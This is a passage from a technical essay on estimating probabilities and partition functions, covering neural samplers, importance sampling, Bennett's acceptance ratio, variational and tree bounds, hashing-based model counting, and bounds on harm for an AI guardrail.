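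The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would give the same accuracy as the draws after this correction, as a fraction of the draws made. On a 128 by 128 grid at the critical temperature, the network reached 0.84, compared with 0.03 for an earlier neural sampler. Matching the accuracy of 18,400 independent draws would therefore take about 22,000 draws from the new network or about 600,000 from the earlier one. On a 180 by 180 grid, the largest on which anyone had trained a neural sampler, the new network reached 0.59 after eight days of training.

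A small relative error in log Z can produce a large error in Z, because log Z is about 15,200 on the smaller grid. An older network's relative error of 0.00015 in the free energy put its estimate of Z off by a factor of 10. The new network's relative error of 0.0000055 makes its uncorrected estimate about 8 percent too low. On the larger grid, the estimate was about 23 percent too low.

The researchers also tried 64 by 64 spin glasses, grids whose links randomly favor agreement or disagreement. After 48 hours of training, the effective sample size was between 0.7 and 0.8 at a moderate temperature, but at most 0.3 at a lower one. They write that neural samplers can't yet compete with the best conventional simulations of spin systems.

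*Sampling the XY model with an attention-based neural network* (Białas, Morales and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar network to spins that can point in any direction in a plane. The effective sample size fell from 0.98 on a 16 by 16 grid to 0.07 on a 96 by 96 grid. Averaging the network's probabilities over 64 shifts and rotations of the larger grid raised the 0.07 to 0.81, but took four times as much computation.

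A high effective sample size can hide a missing mode. A network that produced only mostly-up states of a cold Ising grid could score close to 1, because those states would have the right frequencies relative to one another. It would still give 100 percent for "most spins are up", when the right answer is about 50 percent. Its estimate of Z would be too low by a factor of only two, a smaller error than the older network's factor of 10 on the 128 by 128 grid. Reweighting can't restore the missing states, because it only changes the weights of states the network has produced.

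To check for missing modes, Białas, Morales and colleagues compared their network with a million states from a conventional algorithm that flips whole clusters of spins. They found none missing at any grid size. But they say the only way to detect missing modes is generally to compare the results with another method's, and no such cluster algorithm is available for many models, including spin glasses.

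## Estimating the ratio between the two sides

Counting the sampled states that give a yes works badly if yes is very rare or if the sampler gets stuck on one side. Physicists and chemists have long estimated the ratio of the two masses directly instead, or equivalently the difference between their free energies.

Researchers who estimate this ratio are often answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a protein is folded. *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* (Xie, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) computes a protein's folding free energy from the odds that it is folded. It uses BioEmu, a neural network that generates each protein shape independently, so it can't get stuck the way a Markov chain does. Even so, for a protein with a folding free energy of −10 kilocalories per mole, only one in 19 million shapes is unfolded at room temperature. Finding one would take about a year on a single graphics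 processor.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws states from a convenient distribution and weights them to correct for its difference from the distribution of interest. For example, the probability that 100 fair coins show at least 90 heads is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. To estimate it, one can toss 100 coins that each land heads 90 percent of the time. Each result with at least 90 heads gets a weight equal to its probability with fair coins divided by its probability with the biased ones, and every other result gets zero. The average weight estimates the answer. About 500 tosses of the whole set give a standard error of 10 percent of the answer, while fair coins would need more than 10¹⁸ tosses of the set for the same precision.

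The same method works for energies. Suppose E_A and E_B are two energy functions on the same states, with total weights Z_A and Z_B. Then

Z_B / Z_A = average of exp(E_A(w) − E_B(w)) over states w drawn from A

This works because a draw from A is state w with probability exp(−E_A(w))/Z_A. Multiplying this by the correction gives exp(−E_B(w))/Z_A, and summing over all states gives Z_B/Z_A. The calculation uses only the energies of individual states, but the draws from A have to fall where B has most of its probability.

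### Connecting two sides that share no states

If A is the no side and B is the yes side, the estimated ratio is always zero. The two sides of a proposition have no states in common, so every state drawn from the no side has zero weight on the yes side.

A ball sits on a track with a hill in the middle. It can rest in any of three positions on each side of the hill, and the question is whether it is on the right.

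| Distance from the middle | Energy on the left ("no") | Energy on the right ("yes") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.5 |

The left well has mass 1.418 and the right well 0.0112, so the log odds are −4.84 and the probability of yes is 0.8 percent. Plain sampling takes about 13,000 independent draws to estimate the odds with a standard error of 10 percent.

One way to connect the wells is a map that turns each state on one side into a state on the other. Here the map can be a reflection. We draw positions on the left, reflect each one, and record exp(energy before − energy after). Each value is either 0.0067 or 0.0111, and their average is 0.0079, the ratio of the masses. Because the values vary so little, six draws are enough for a standard error of 10 percent.

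With continuous variables, the correction must also account for how much the map stretches or squeezes each region. Good maps are rarely obvious, so researchers train neural networks to find them. *Assessing generative modeling approaches for free energy estimates in condensed matter* (2025) describes how an invertible network can connect two distributions that don't overlap.

Another option is to relax the constraint. Sampling only the right well amounts to putting an infinite penalty on the left one. With a penalty of 5 instead, the ball is on the right 54 percent of the time, so the odds are 1.17. Multiplying by exp(−5) undoes the penalty and gives 0.0079 again. This takes about 400 draws, provided the sampler can cross the hill. A penalty of 4.84 would make the two sides equally likely, so finding the balancing penalty is the same as finding the log odds.

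We can also compare the two sides by measuring each against a *common reference*, a distribution that is easy to sample and covers both wells. For the ball, this could be a uniform choice among the six positions. Importance sampling from the reference gives the mass of each well relative to it, and dividing one mass by the other cancels the reference.

### Bennett's acceptance ratio

The mirror method uses draws only from the left, although draws from the right contain information too. In 1976 the physicist Charles Bennett found the best way to combine draws from both sides. His method is easiest to understand as training a classifier.

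Draw 1,000 positions from each well and reflect those from the right, so that all 2,000 lie on the same three positions. Then hide which well each one came from and try to guess. Let D be the energy a position has on the right minus the energy it has on the left, and let L be the log odds, log Z_yes − log Z_no. By Bayes' rule,

P(the draw came from the right) = 1 / (1 + exp(D + L))

This is the formula for logistic regression, a standard classifier. Logistic regression usually has several unknown coefficients, but here D is known for every draw and only L has to be fitted.

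The best fit is the value of L at which the probabilities for all 2,000 draws add up to 1,000, the number of draws that came from the right. With typical draws, L = −4 gives a total of 606, which is too low, and L = −6 gives 1,516, which is too high. The total is 1,000 at L = −4.84, the correct log odds.

*Comparison of free energy estimators and their dependence on dissipated work* (2012) credits this derivation to Shirts and colleagues. According to *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022), no other method that uses the energies sampled in the two states has a lower variance. Statisticians reached the same method independently. *Bayesian Multistate Bennett Acceptance Ratio Methods* (2023) shows that Charles Geyer's "reverse logistic regression" is equivalent to the version for more than two distributions. In *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance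 sampling, and bridge sampling*, Martino (2026) adds noise-contrastive estimation, which trains energy-based models to distinguish data from artificial noise. It also reduces to Bennett's method when the energy function is fixed and only Z is unknown.

The original name refers to an imaginary Markov chain, which Martino describes as keeping its state but sometimes proposing to switch from one energy function to the other. In the long run, the time the chain spends with each function is proportional to that function's Z. Detailed balance then makes the ratio of the two Zs equal to the average probability of accepting a switch in one direction divided by the average in the other. Those averages can be computed from existing draws without running the chain.

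### How many draws the overlap requires

Bennett's method still needs the two distributions to overlap once a map or a reference has connected them. The usual measure of overlap for importance sampling is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a target distribution P and a reference Q that supplies the draws, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over states drawn from P, of the state's log probability under P minus its log probability under Q, measured in nats. It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if P gives positive probability to a set of states that has zero probability under Q.

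Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly exp(D) draws are both necessary and sufficient when log(P/Q) stays close to its average, as it often does in large systems. With exp(D + t) draws, the expected error in an estimated probability is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2·√(probability under P that log(P/Q) exceeds D + t/2)

With exp(D − t) draws, where t is large, an estimate of the total weight will almost always be too low. The variance of the draws may be an unreliable way to check whether there are enough.

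Two binomial distributions can illustrate good and bad overlap. Suppose the reference is 100 fair coins. If the target is 100 coins that each land heads 60 percent of the time, the divergence is 2.0 nats and the threshold is about 7 draws, though an accurate estimate takes more. If the target coins land heads 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 36.8 nats and the threshold is about 10¹⁶ draws. With 300 coins in both the reference and this second target, the threshold rises to about 10⁴⁸ draws, because the divergences of independent variables add up.

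The theorem also explains why plain sampling has trouble with rare events. The yes side's own distribution gives each yes state 1/P(yes) times the probability that the whole model gives it. The divergence between them is therefore log(1/P(yes)), and the threshold is 1/P(yes) draws. For at least 90 heads in 100 tosses, the threshold is about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ draws. Drawing from the coins biased toward heads instead reduces the divergence from 38.7 to 1.6 nats and the threshold to about 5 draws.

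Statisticians more often judge importance sampling by its variance than by the KL divergence, and the variance can make it look much worse. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that a few rare but enormous weights can dominate the variance, while the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the effect of the largest ones. The variance can be infinite when the divergence is finite.

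The KL divergence can also underestimate the number of draws needed, because the theorem's threshold is only reliable if log(P/Q) doesn't vary much. Suppose 10 percent of the target's weight lies in a region that comes up once in 12 billion draws from the reference, and the two distributions otherwise have the same shape. The divergence is only 2 nats, so the threshold is about 7 draws. Seven draws would give a fair estimate of the total weight, about 10 percent too low, but getting within 5 percent would take billions. If that region is the yes side, the estimated probability of yes will be zero until a draw lands there.

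Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, work out how many draws this takes. If all we know about two distributions is that their KL divergence is at most D, then about exp(c·D/ε)/ε draws, where c is a constant, are enough to estimate the partition function to within a relative error ε, and that many can be necessary. If we instead know the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of P/Q over draws from the reference Q, then the number of draws needed is at most about that divergence divided by ε². If the distributions share no states, no finite number of draws is enough.

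They characterize the exact requirement by integrated coverage, which measures how much of the target's weight lies where P/Q is large. They also prove that producing a sample from the target takes fewer draws than estimating its partition function Z. If P/Q is bounded, the number of draws needed for one approximate sample grows only as log(1/ε), while the number needed to estimate Z grows as 1/ε². This is consistent with the 1986 equivalence between sampling and counting, which ignores differences of this size and lets the algorithm fix variables one at a time.

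### A path of intermediate distributions

When two distributions overlap too little, one can put others between them. Going directly from 100 fair coins to 100 coins that each have a 90 percent chance of heads took about 10¹⁶ draws. With 20 steps, each set of coins is only slightly more biased than the last. Importance sampling estimates the ratio for each step, and the logarithms of these ratios add up to the logarithm of the overall ratio. About 500 draws per step, or 10,000 altogether, give that logarithm with a standard error of 0.1 nats.

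*Rapid Neural Network Prediction of Linear Block Copolymer Free Energies* (2026) uses this approach for polymers, applying Bennett's method to neighboring states and adding up the results. This is much more numerically stable than a single calculation from one end to the other.

*Thermodynamic integration* replaces the ratios with averages. If a setting λ changes the energy function gradually from E_0 to E_1, the free energy changes at the rate

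dF/dλ = average of dE_λ(w)/dλ over states drawn at λ

Adding up this slope along the path gives the difference in free energy. For the coins, suppose the energy is −λ times the number of heads. The coins are then fair at λ = 0 and land heads 90 percent of the time at λ = 2.2. The slope is minus the average number of heads, so we can estimate the difference by counting heads at about 20 settings of λ and adding up the results. This again takes roughly 10,000 draws.

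Both methods need good samples at every step. *Annealed importance sampling* needs them only at the start:

1. Draw a state from the first distribution and give it weight 1.
2. Switch to the next energy function without changing the state, and multiply the weight by exp(old energy − new energy).
3. Take a few Markov chain steps under the new energy function.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last distribution.
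5. Average the final weights of many such runs to estimate Z_last/Z_first.

The average is correct in expectation even if the chain never reaches equilibrium as the energies change. But the weights may then vary so much that an accurate estimate needs an impractical number of runs. Physicists know the same result as the Jarzynski equality, in which the logarithm of a run's weight is minus the work done on the system. He, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Free energy Estimation on Any State Space*, point out that the average work in excess of the free-energy difference is a KL divergence between the process and its reverse. When the energies change very slowly, this excess is close to zero, so each run gives nearly the same weight.

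For a yes-or-no question, a path can connect each side to a common reference. In the cold Ising grid, one can restrict the model to states with mostly up spins and gradually weaken the links to zero, then do the same for mostly down spins. With no links, the two sides have the same mass, so the log odds are the difference between the changes in log mass along the two paths. A path that slowly changed an outside field from favoring up to favoring down would work poorly, because a large cold grid switches abruptly at zero field. As Gabrié's warning about gradual cooling suggests, intermediate steps help only if the system changes gradually between them.

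### What an error in nats does to the answer

All these methods estimate the log odds. An error of δ nats multiplies the odds by exp(δ), and how much this changes the probability depends on the probability's true value.

| Correct P(yes) | 0.1 nats too high | 1 nat too high | 3 nats too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000027 | 0.000020 |

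When the probability is near 0.5, a small error in the log odds changes it by about a quarter of the error in nats. For rare events, adding one nat to the log odds multiplies the probability by almost 2.7. If the log odds were one nat too high, a guardrail with a 2 percent limit would wrongly block an action whose true probability of harm is 1 percent.

The probability depends on the total error, but physicists often report free energies per particle. In one experiment, He, Ou and colleagues trained networks to transform Ising grids at one temperature into grids at another. On a 32 by 32 grid, one network estimated the free-energy difference as −0.1439 per spin, and the exact value is −0.1448. The error is less than 1 percent, but it adds up to almost 1 nat over 1,024 spins. If the two grids were the two sides of a question with even odds, this error would change the answer from 0.50 to 0.73.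 A different network, which generates the spins one at a time and estimates the free energy itself instead of a difference, was within 0.1 nats of the exact total at all three temperatures tested.

### Learned samplers and bridges

The same researchers also used a simple starting distribution as a common reference. They trained a network to connect it to a fluid of 55 particles, each with a position and a spin, at several strengths of attraction, then subtracted the results. The three estimated differences, between 320 and 455 nats, were all within about 0.2 nats of benchmark values from the multistate version of Bennett's method. An error of that size would move a probability of 0.50 to at most 0.55.

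He, Blessing and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Neural Samplers on Discrete Spaces*, come closer to a yes-or-no question. Alanine dipeptide, a molecule of 22 atoms, has two groups of shapes separated by an energy barrier. Their sampler, DIG-IN, learned to transform one group into the other, using simulated samples of the first group but only the energy function for the second. It estimated the log ratio of the masses as −4.458, while conventional simulation gave a reference value of −4.44. These correspond to probabilities of 1.15 and 1.17 percent. An earlier method that used samples from both groups estimated −4.56, or 1.04 percent. DIG-IN's effective sample size was only about 5 percent, so it needed many runs to reach this accuracy.

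On a cold 25 by 25 Ising grid, two older neural samplers had effective sample sizes of about 98 percent even though each sampled only one of the two modes, so their estimates of log Z were off by log 2, or 0.693 nats. DIG-IN sampled both modes, and its error in log Z was less than 0.001 nats. On a grid of 2,500 spins, a single DIG-IN network also learned how the modes' relative weights change with temperature and with a field that favors one of them.

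For protein folding, Xie and colleagues relax the constraint by steering BioEmu with a penalty that depends on how far a shape has moved from folded to unfolded. They then correct for the penalty by reweighting. In a test on artificial double wells, the rarer well had a probability between one in ten and one in a million. The number of unsteered samples needed grew exponentially with the energy difference, but 10 to 100 steered samples were always enough. They call this the best case because they knew the perfect penalty in advance.

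When the right penalty is unknown, their method starts with no penalty, then raises and lowers it in steps of about 2 nats until each state dominates at one end of the range. It adds intermediate penalties wherever neighboring distributions overlap too little, then combines all the samples with the multistate version of Bennett's method.

They tried steering on 26 real proteins, using a single penalty chosen for each. They excluded five because the steered samples overlapped too little with BioEmu's own distribution, and three more because there was no reliable value to compare against. For the other 18, about 1,000 steered samples gave free energies close to those from long unsteered runs. They counted an estimate as converged when its average error was below 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is fairly loose for a probability. At room temperature, that is about 1.7 nats, so a protein that is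 unfolded one time in 4,400 could come out as one in 800 or one in 24,000. The comparison is also with BioEmu's own distribution, so it doesn't test whether BioEmu is right about the real protein.

### Energies with the wrong relative depth

Even a perfect estimate of the ratio is only as accurate as the energy function. *Score matching*, a popular way to train one, fits the slope of the energy instead of its height, because taking the slope removes Z. But if two wells are far apart, raising one by 3 nats leaves the slopes inside both unchanged and changes only the slopes between them, where there is almost no data. Score matching can therefore learn the shape of each well accurately and still get the odds between them wrong.

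In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) show that changing the left curve's share of a mixture of two bell curves from 20 to 80 percent has almost no effect on the slopes. To remedy this, they add different amounts of noise to the data and train the energy function to classify each example by the amount it received. With enough noise the wells merge, so the energy function can no longer treat them separately. As in Bennett's method, the classifier computes its probabilities from energies and normalizing constants, but here it must learn the energies as well. They prove that only the correct distributions minimize the objective that combines this training with score matching.

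### How far this is from a world model

The molecules and grids in these experiments are much simpler than the world in which a guardrail would operate. Researchers knew which two states to compare and usually had an exact formula or a long simulation to check their results against. For proteins, they also had a natural measure of progress from folded to unfolded. No comparable measure exists for going from worlds where an action is harmless to worlds where it hurts someone, and harm can happen in many unrelated ways. A map that connects one pair of sides may also be useless for the next question, so each query could require training a new one.

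Bennett's method also needs draws from both sides. For a question that depends on a long logical formula, finding even one state in which the answer is yes can be NP-hard. Importance sampling from a common reference doesn't need draws from the yes side, but it returns zero until the reference produces a yes state.

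## Bounds on each side and the interval they give

When importance sampling returns zero for the yes side, its mass may really be tiny, or the draws may have missed it. A bound is more informative because it comes with a guarantee. Suppose we know that log Z_yes lies between L_yes and U_yes, and that log Z_no lies between L_no and U_no. The log odds are the difference between the two log masses, so they are lowest when the yes side is as small as its bounds allow and the no side as large. The opposite case gives the highest value:

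L_yes − U_no ≤ log odds of yes ≤ U_yes − L_no

As probabilities, this becomes

1 / (1 + exp(U_no − L_yes)) ≤ P(yes) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(L_no − U_yes))

Each end of the interval requires a lower bound on one side's mass and an upper bound on the other's. The ratio of two lower bounds doesn't bound the odds. If we know only that both masses are at least 1, either could be a million times the other, so the probability could be almost anything, even though dividing one bound by the other gives even odds.

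Two lower bounds are enough if we also know the total. In a Bayesian network without context, the total is 1, so if harmless states have at least 99 percent of the mass, harm has at most 1 percent. The total is usually unknown when we use an energy function or add context.

A given uncertainty in the log masses affects P(yes) least when one side dominates. If both log masses lie between −1 and 1, the log odds lie between −2 and 2, and P(yes) could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If log Z_yes lies between −10 and −8 and log Z_no between 0 and 0.5, the log odds lie between −10.5 and −8. P(yes) is then between 0.003 and 0.034 percent, although the bounds on log Z_yes are still two nats apart. A guardrail with a 1 percent limit on P(yes) could approve the action in the second example immediately, because approval only requires U_yes − L_no to be below −4.6, and here it is −8.

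Bounding the sides separately can also widen the interval unnecessarily, because it ignores factors that cancel. In the model where rain is independent of a thousand other variables, both masses contain the factor S, which cancels in the ratio. But if our bounds on log S are 5 nats apart, the bounds on each log mass are also 5 nats apart, and the interval for the log odds is 10 nats wide.

### Lower bounds from a trial distribution

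To get a lower bound on the yes side, we can choose any distribution q over the yes states and rewrite the mass as an average over draws from q:

log Z_yes = log Σ q(w) · exp(−E(w)) / q(w)

Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Therefore

log Z_yes ≥ −(average energy under q) + (entropy of q)

The bound is below the true value by exactly the KL divergence from q to the model's distribution over the yes states. Such bounds are called *variational* because one varies q to make them as high as possible.

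On the rainy side of the garden, the log mass is −0.55. Putting all of q on the lowest-energy rainy state gives a bound of −1.20, so the shortcut of using only the lowest energy is a variational lower bound. Splitting q evenly between the two rainy states with wet grass gives −1.35 + 0.69 = −0.66, which is much closer to the true value.

In a large model, q has to be simple enough to handle. The *mean field* method keeps it simple by treating all the variables as independent under q. A neural network that generates states can be far more flexible. Białas and colleagues trained their Transformer for Ising grids by raising this lower bound, so its uncorrected estimates of Z were too low, by 8 and 23 percent.

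### Upper bounds from trees

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* why good upper bounds are harder to find than lower bounds. A lower bound only requires finding some states with a lot of weight, while an upper bound requires ruling out additional weight in all the others. Multiplying the number of states by the largest weight always gives an upper bound, but with 2²⁹⁹ states on a side, it can be far too high.

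*A new class of upper bounds on the log partition function* (Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky, 2013) describes a better method, which dates from 2002. The method expresses a hard model's link strengths as an average of the link strengths of several trees, which variable elimination can sum exactly. Because log Z is a convex function of the link strengths, the hard model's log Z is at most the average of the trees' log Z values.

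An example is a ring of four spins, where each linked pair has energy −1 if the spins agree and +1 if they differ. Removing one link leaves a chain, which is a tree. There are four such chains, and each link appears in three of them. If we make the remaining links 4/3 as strong, the average over the four chains is the original ring. Each chain has a log Z of 4.89, so the ring's log Z is at most 4.89. The exact value is 4.80.

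The trees can have different weights. In one of the paper's examples, a ring has one link three times as strong as the others. Equal weights give a bound of 6.345, and the best weights, which keep the strong link in every tree, give 6.339, while the exact value is 6.333. A grid of 81 variables has about 8 × 10³³ trees. Wainwright and colleagues optimize over all of them without listing them by solving an equivalent problem whose size depends only on the numbers of variables and links.

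On grids of 36 and 81 variables, the relative error of the tree-reweighted upper bound was one-third to one-half that of the mean field lower bound. The upper bound did much worse when each of nine variables was linked to every other, and was very poor when some of those links favored agreement and others disagreement. This is discouraging for neural world models, which can link every variable to every other. *Negative Tree Reweighted Belief Propagation* (2012) shows that the same algorithm can also produce lower bounds if the trees have different weights. These bounds are significantly better than those from simple mean field.

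Ravikumar and Lafferty (2012), in *Variational Chernoff Bounds for Graphical Models*, turn such bounds into intervals for probabilities by bounding log Z_yes and log Z and subtracting. In tests on models with nine yes-or-no variables, they combined tree bounds with mean field bounds to bound the probability that a single variable is "yes". The average interval width ranged from 0.002 to 0.45, depending on the links. A related method that gives an estimate without a guarantee was usually closer to the truth, with average errors between 0.01 and 0.04.

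They also point out that the restricted model may be too complicated for tree bounds even if the original wasn't. Fixing one variable adds no links to the model, but a proposition about many variables can link them all together.

### How many states are better than this one?

A recent upper bound comes from research on machines that search for low-energy states. In *Quantifying the remaining search space in analogue optimisation*, Nagerl, Naceur and Berloff (2026) ask how many states have an energy of at most e, the energy of the state a machine has found. If all states are equally likely, the fraction of such states is the probability of a yes to "Is the energy at most e?"

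For any positive number β, the quantity exp(β(e − E(w))) is at least 1 for every yes state and positive for every other state. Adding it up over all states therefore gives at least the number of yes states:

number of yes states ≤ exp(βe) · Z(β)

Here Z(β) is the partition function at inverse temperature β. Any upper bound on Z(β) can replace it, and one can try many values of β and keep the best result. To bound Z(β), Nagerl and colleagues sum over one spin at a time. An exact sum would link the remaining spins in complicated ways, so at each step they replace the result with a slightly larger expression that links them only in pairs. For n densely linked spins, the number of operations for one setting of the method grows as n³.

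They compared the bound with exact counts for problems with 18 variables. These are the median results:

| Exact fraction of states | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0.00076% | 0.044% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 46% |

The bound is 57 times too high in the first row, but it still proves that the event is rare. In the last row it is less than five times too high but gives little information. For problems with 1,000 variables, the median bound was below 10⁻¹⁴⁴ in all five families tested. No feasible number of random draws could establish a bound that low. But there are about 10³⁰¹ states, so up to 10¹⁵⁷ of them could still be better. Nagerl and colleagues recommend ordinary sampling for common events and their bounds for rare ones.

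Neural networks can learn upper bounds too. *Learning to Bound* (2026) trains a network on 20,000 examples from each model, then calibrates its predictions statistically so that they can serve as upper bounds. These bounds apply to the weight of the most probable state, so bounding a side's mass would require multiplying by the number of states on that side.

### Why estimates of harm tend to be too low

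Importance sampling and annealed importance sampling give *unbiased* estimates of a mass, meaning that the average over many repetitions is correct. However, the errors above and below the true mass can be very different.

The estimates can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality, the chance that an estimate exceeds k times its average is at most 1/k. Setting k = exp(b) shows that the chance of overestimating the log mass by more than b nats is at most exp(−b), which is about 5 percent for 3 nats. There is no such limit on underestimates.

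Suppose 99 percent of the yes side's mass lies in a region that the reference distribution reaches once in a million draws. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the region, and when it does, the estimate is about 100 times too low. The rest of the time, the estimate is about 990 times too high, and these rare overestimates make it correct on average. If the region held 99.9999 percent of the mass, the usual estimate would be a million times too low.

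Repeating the calculation a few times won't reveal the problem, because nearly every run will give the same wrong answer. Switching algorithms may not reveal it either. Grosse and colleagues report that seemingly very different algorithms can agree closely, with high confidence, on a value that is far from the truth.

If the yes side is harm, missing a harmful region makes the action look safer than it is. Missing a harmless region has the opposite effect, but ordinary, harmless outcomes are usually easier for a guardrail to sample than rare accidents of many unrelated kinds.

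To certify that an action is safe, the guardrail needs a lower bound on the harmless mass and an upper bound on the harmful mass. The lower bound is easy to get from an unbiased estimate of the mass, because subtracting 3 nats from the log of that estimate gives a number below the true log mass at least 95 percent of the time. The upper bound is harder to get because it has to limit the harmful mass even in regions nobody has examined.

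### Annealing in reverse

We can get an upper bound on Z from samples by estimating 1/Z instead of Z. If an unbiased estimate of 1/Z is unlikely to be much too high, its reciprocal is unlikely to be far below Z.

Grosse and colleagues do this by also running annealed importance sampling backwards, starting with an exact draw from the target and ending at the easy reference distribution. The average weight of the backward runs is an unbiased estimate of Z_reference/Z_target. Its reciprocal, multiplied by the known Z_reference, underestimates log Z_target by more than b nats with probability at most exp(−b). They call the combined forward and backward runs *bidirectional Monte Carlo*. With enough intermediate steps, the forward and backward estimates converge, and the true value probably lies between them or close by.

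Once the two results are within a nat of each other, the answer is considered accurate enough for comparing statistical models. An error of a few nats rarely matters there, but it matters a great deal for a yes-or-no question with nearly even odds.

The other difficulty is getting the exact draw. If it comes from a Markov chain that has missed a mode, the reverse run may miss the same mode, and its result is no longer an upper bound. Grosse and colleagues avoid this by using simulated data. In a weather model, for example, they would first draw the hidden causes and then generate observations from them, which makes those causes an exact draw from the distribution of causes given the observations. Nobody has such a draw for real observations, and in 2015 they knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for them. Some models, including certain Ising models, allow exact sampling by other means.

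Bidirectional Monte Carlo is therefore more useful for testing other methods than for answering questions. One can simulate contexts similar to the real ones, measure an estimator's error on them, and hope that the error is about the same on real contexts.

### Counting with random parity constraints

*Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) notes that counting methods based on sampling or variational approximations give either no guarantee or a one-sided guarantee that can be arbitrarily loose. Hashing gives a two-sided guarantee and relies on a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make a logical formula true or proves that there isn't one.

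Suppose a formula about 300 fair coins has about a trillion solutions, too many to list. We can choose a random half of the coins and require the number of heads among them to be even. This *parity constraint* removes about half of the solutions. After 34 such constraints, each with a new random set of coins and a random choice of even or odd, about 64 solutions remain. The solver can list these, and multiplying their number by 2³⁴ estimates the original count.

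Unlike a Markov chain, the method can't overlook a distant cluster of solutions, because each solution survives a constraint with probability one half, wherever it is. Any two solutions survive independently of each other, so the variance of the number of survivors is at most the expected number. With 64 expected survivors, the standard deviation is at most 8, or 12.5 percent of the expected number. The method rules out additional mass by requiring the solver to prove that it has found every survivor.

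*Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025) describes ApproxMC, the leading program of this kind. ApproxMC repeats the procedure and reports the median. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. For a tolerance of 0.8, this means the log count is within 0.59 nats of the true value. The method works even for the "and" propositions on which Karp-Luby fails, such as "every safeguard holds" when that is very unlikely, provided the formula is not too hard for the solver.

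In practice, the counts are much more accurate than guaranteed. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) found that the program's answers were within the tolerance on all 95 problems with a known exact count. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) measured a typical error of 2 percent for a later version with a guaranteed tolerance of 80 percent.

Lei and colleagues made ApproxMC 1.65 to 2.46 times as fast, with the same guarantee, by choosing its internal settings more carefully. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends approximate counting to SMT formulas, which can include arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables. Counters can also use constraints that involve fewer variables, but *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) notes that these come with a weaker guarantee.

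### From counting states to adding up weights

An energy function gives states different weights, so counting them isn't enough. *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) extends hashing to weighted sums with a method called WISH. It uses the fact that a few well-chosen weights determine the total to within a factor of two.

Sorted from heaviest to lightest, the first, second, fourth and eighth of the eight garden states have weights 1, 0.3679, 0.2231 and 0.0025. The third and fourth states must each weigh at least 0.2231, and the last four at least 0.0025 each, so the total is at least 1 + 0.3679 + 2 × 0.2231 + 4 × 0.0025 = 1.82. Using the largest weight each state could have instead gives an upper bound of 3.63. The exact total is 1.98. With 300 variables, 301 weights are enough to compute both bounds.

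Finding the weight in position 2ⁱ would normally require sorting all the states. WISH instead adds i random parity constraints, which about one state in 2ⁱ satisfies, and searches for the heaviest of those states. The median result over many repetitions is usually close to the weight in position 2ⁱ. With high probability, the resulting estimate is within a factor of 16 of Z, and more computation can reduce that factor to any value above 1.

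This reduces the sum to finding the lowest energy, the kind of problem LeCun prefers, but that problem has to be solved many times. With the constants in the proof, 300 variables and 95 percent confidence require about 1.2 million searches. Each search is NP-hard in general, though the searches can run in parallel and modern solvers are often fast. Using a good state that the solver hasn't proved is the best can only lower the estimate, so the guarantee against underestimating the mass is lost.

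A factor of 16 is 2.8 nats. If WISH gave equal estimates for the two sides, the probability of yes could be anywhere from 0.4 to 99.6 percent. If its estimate for the yes side were 20 nats lower than for the no side, the probability of yes would be less than one in a million.

### Bounding harm when the theory is uncertain

All these bounds assume a single known energy function. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. If several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is right, the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is a safe upper bound. Averaging their predictions could hide a correct warning from a minority of the theories.

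When there are many theories, some far-fetched one will predict disaster for almost any action, so Bengio and colleagues consider only the plausible ones. They rank the theories by *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the data. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Share |
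|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

In this invented example, the average prediction is 5.7 percent. With α = 0.05, all three theories are plausible and the bound is 50 percent. With α = 0.2, theory C is excluded and the bound is 2 percent, which is below the average.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory remains plausible however much data comes in. The largest prediction among the plausible theories is then an upper bound at every step. The proof uses an inequality similar to Markov's. When the data follow the true theory, one divided by its posterior probability doesn't increase on average, so the posterior is unlikely ever to become very small.

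The guardrail was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction. There were only 1,024 possible theories, so a computer could calculate the posterior exactly. A guarantee with 95 percent confidence would require α to be below 0.00005.

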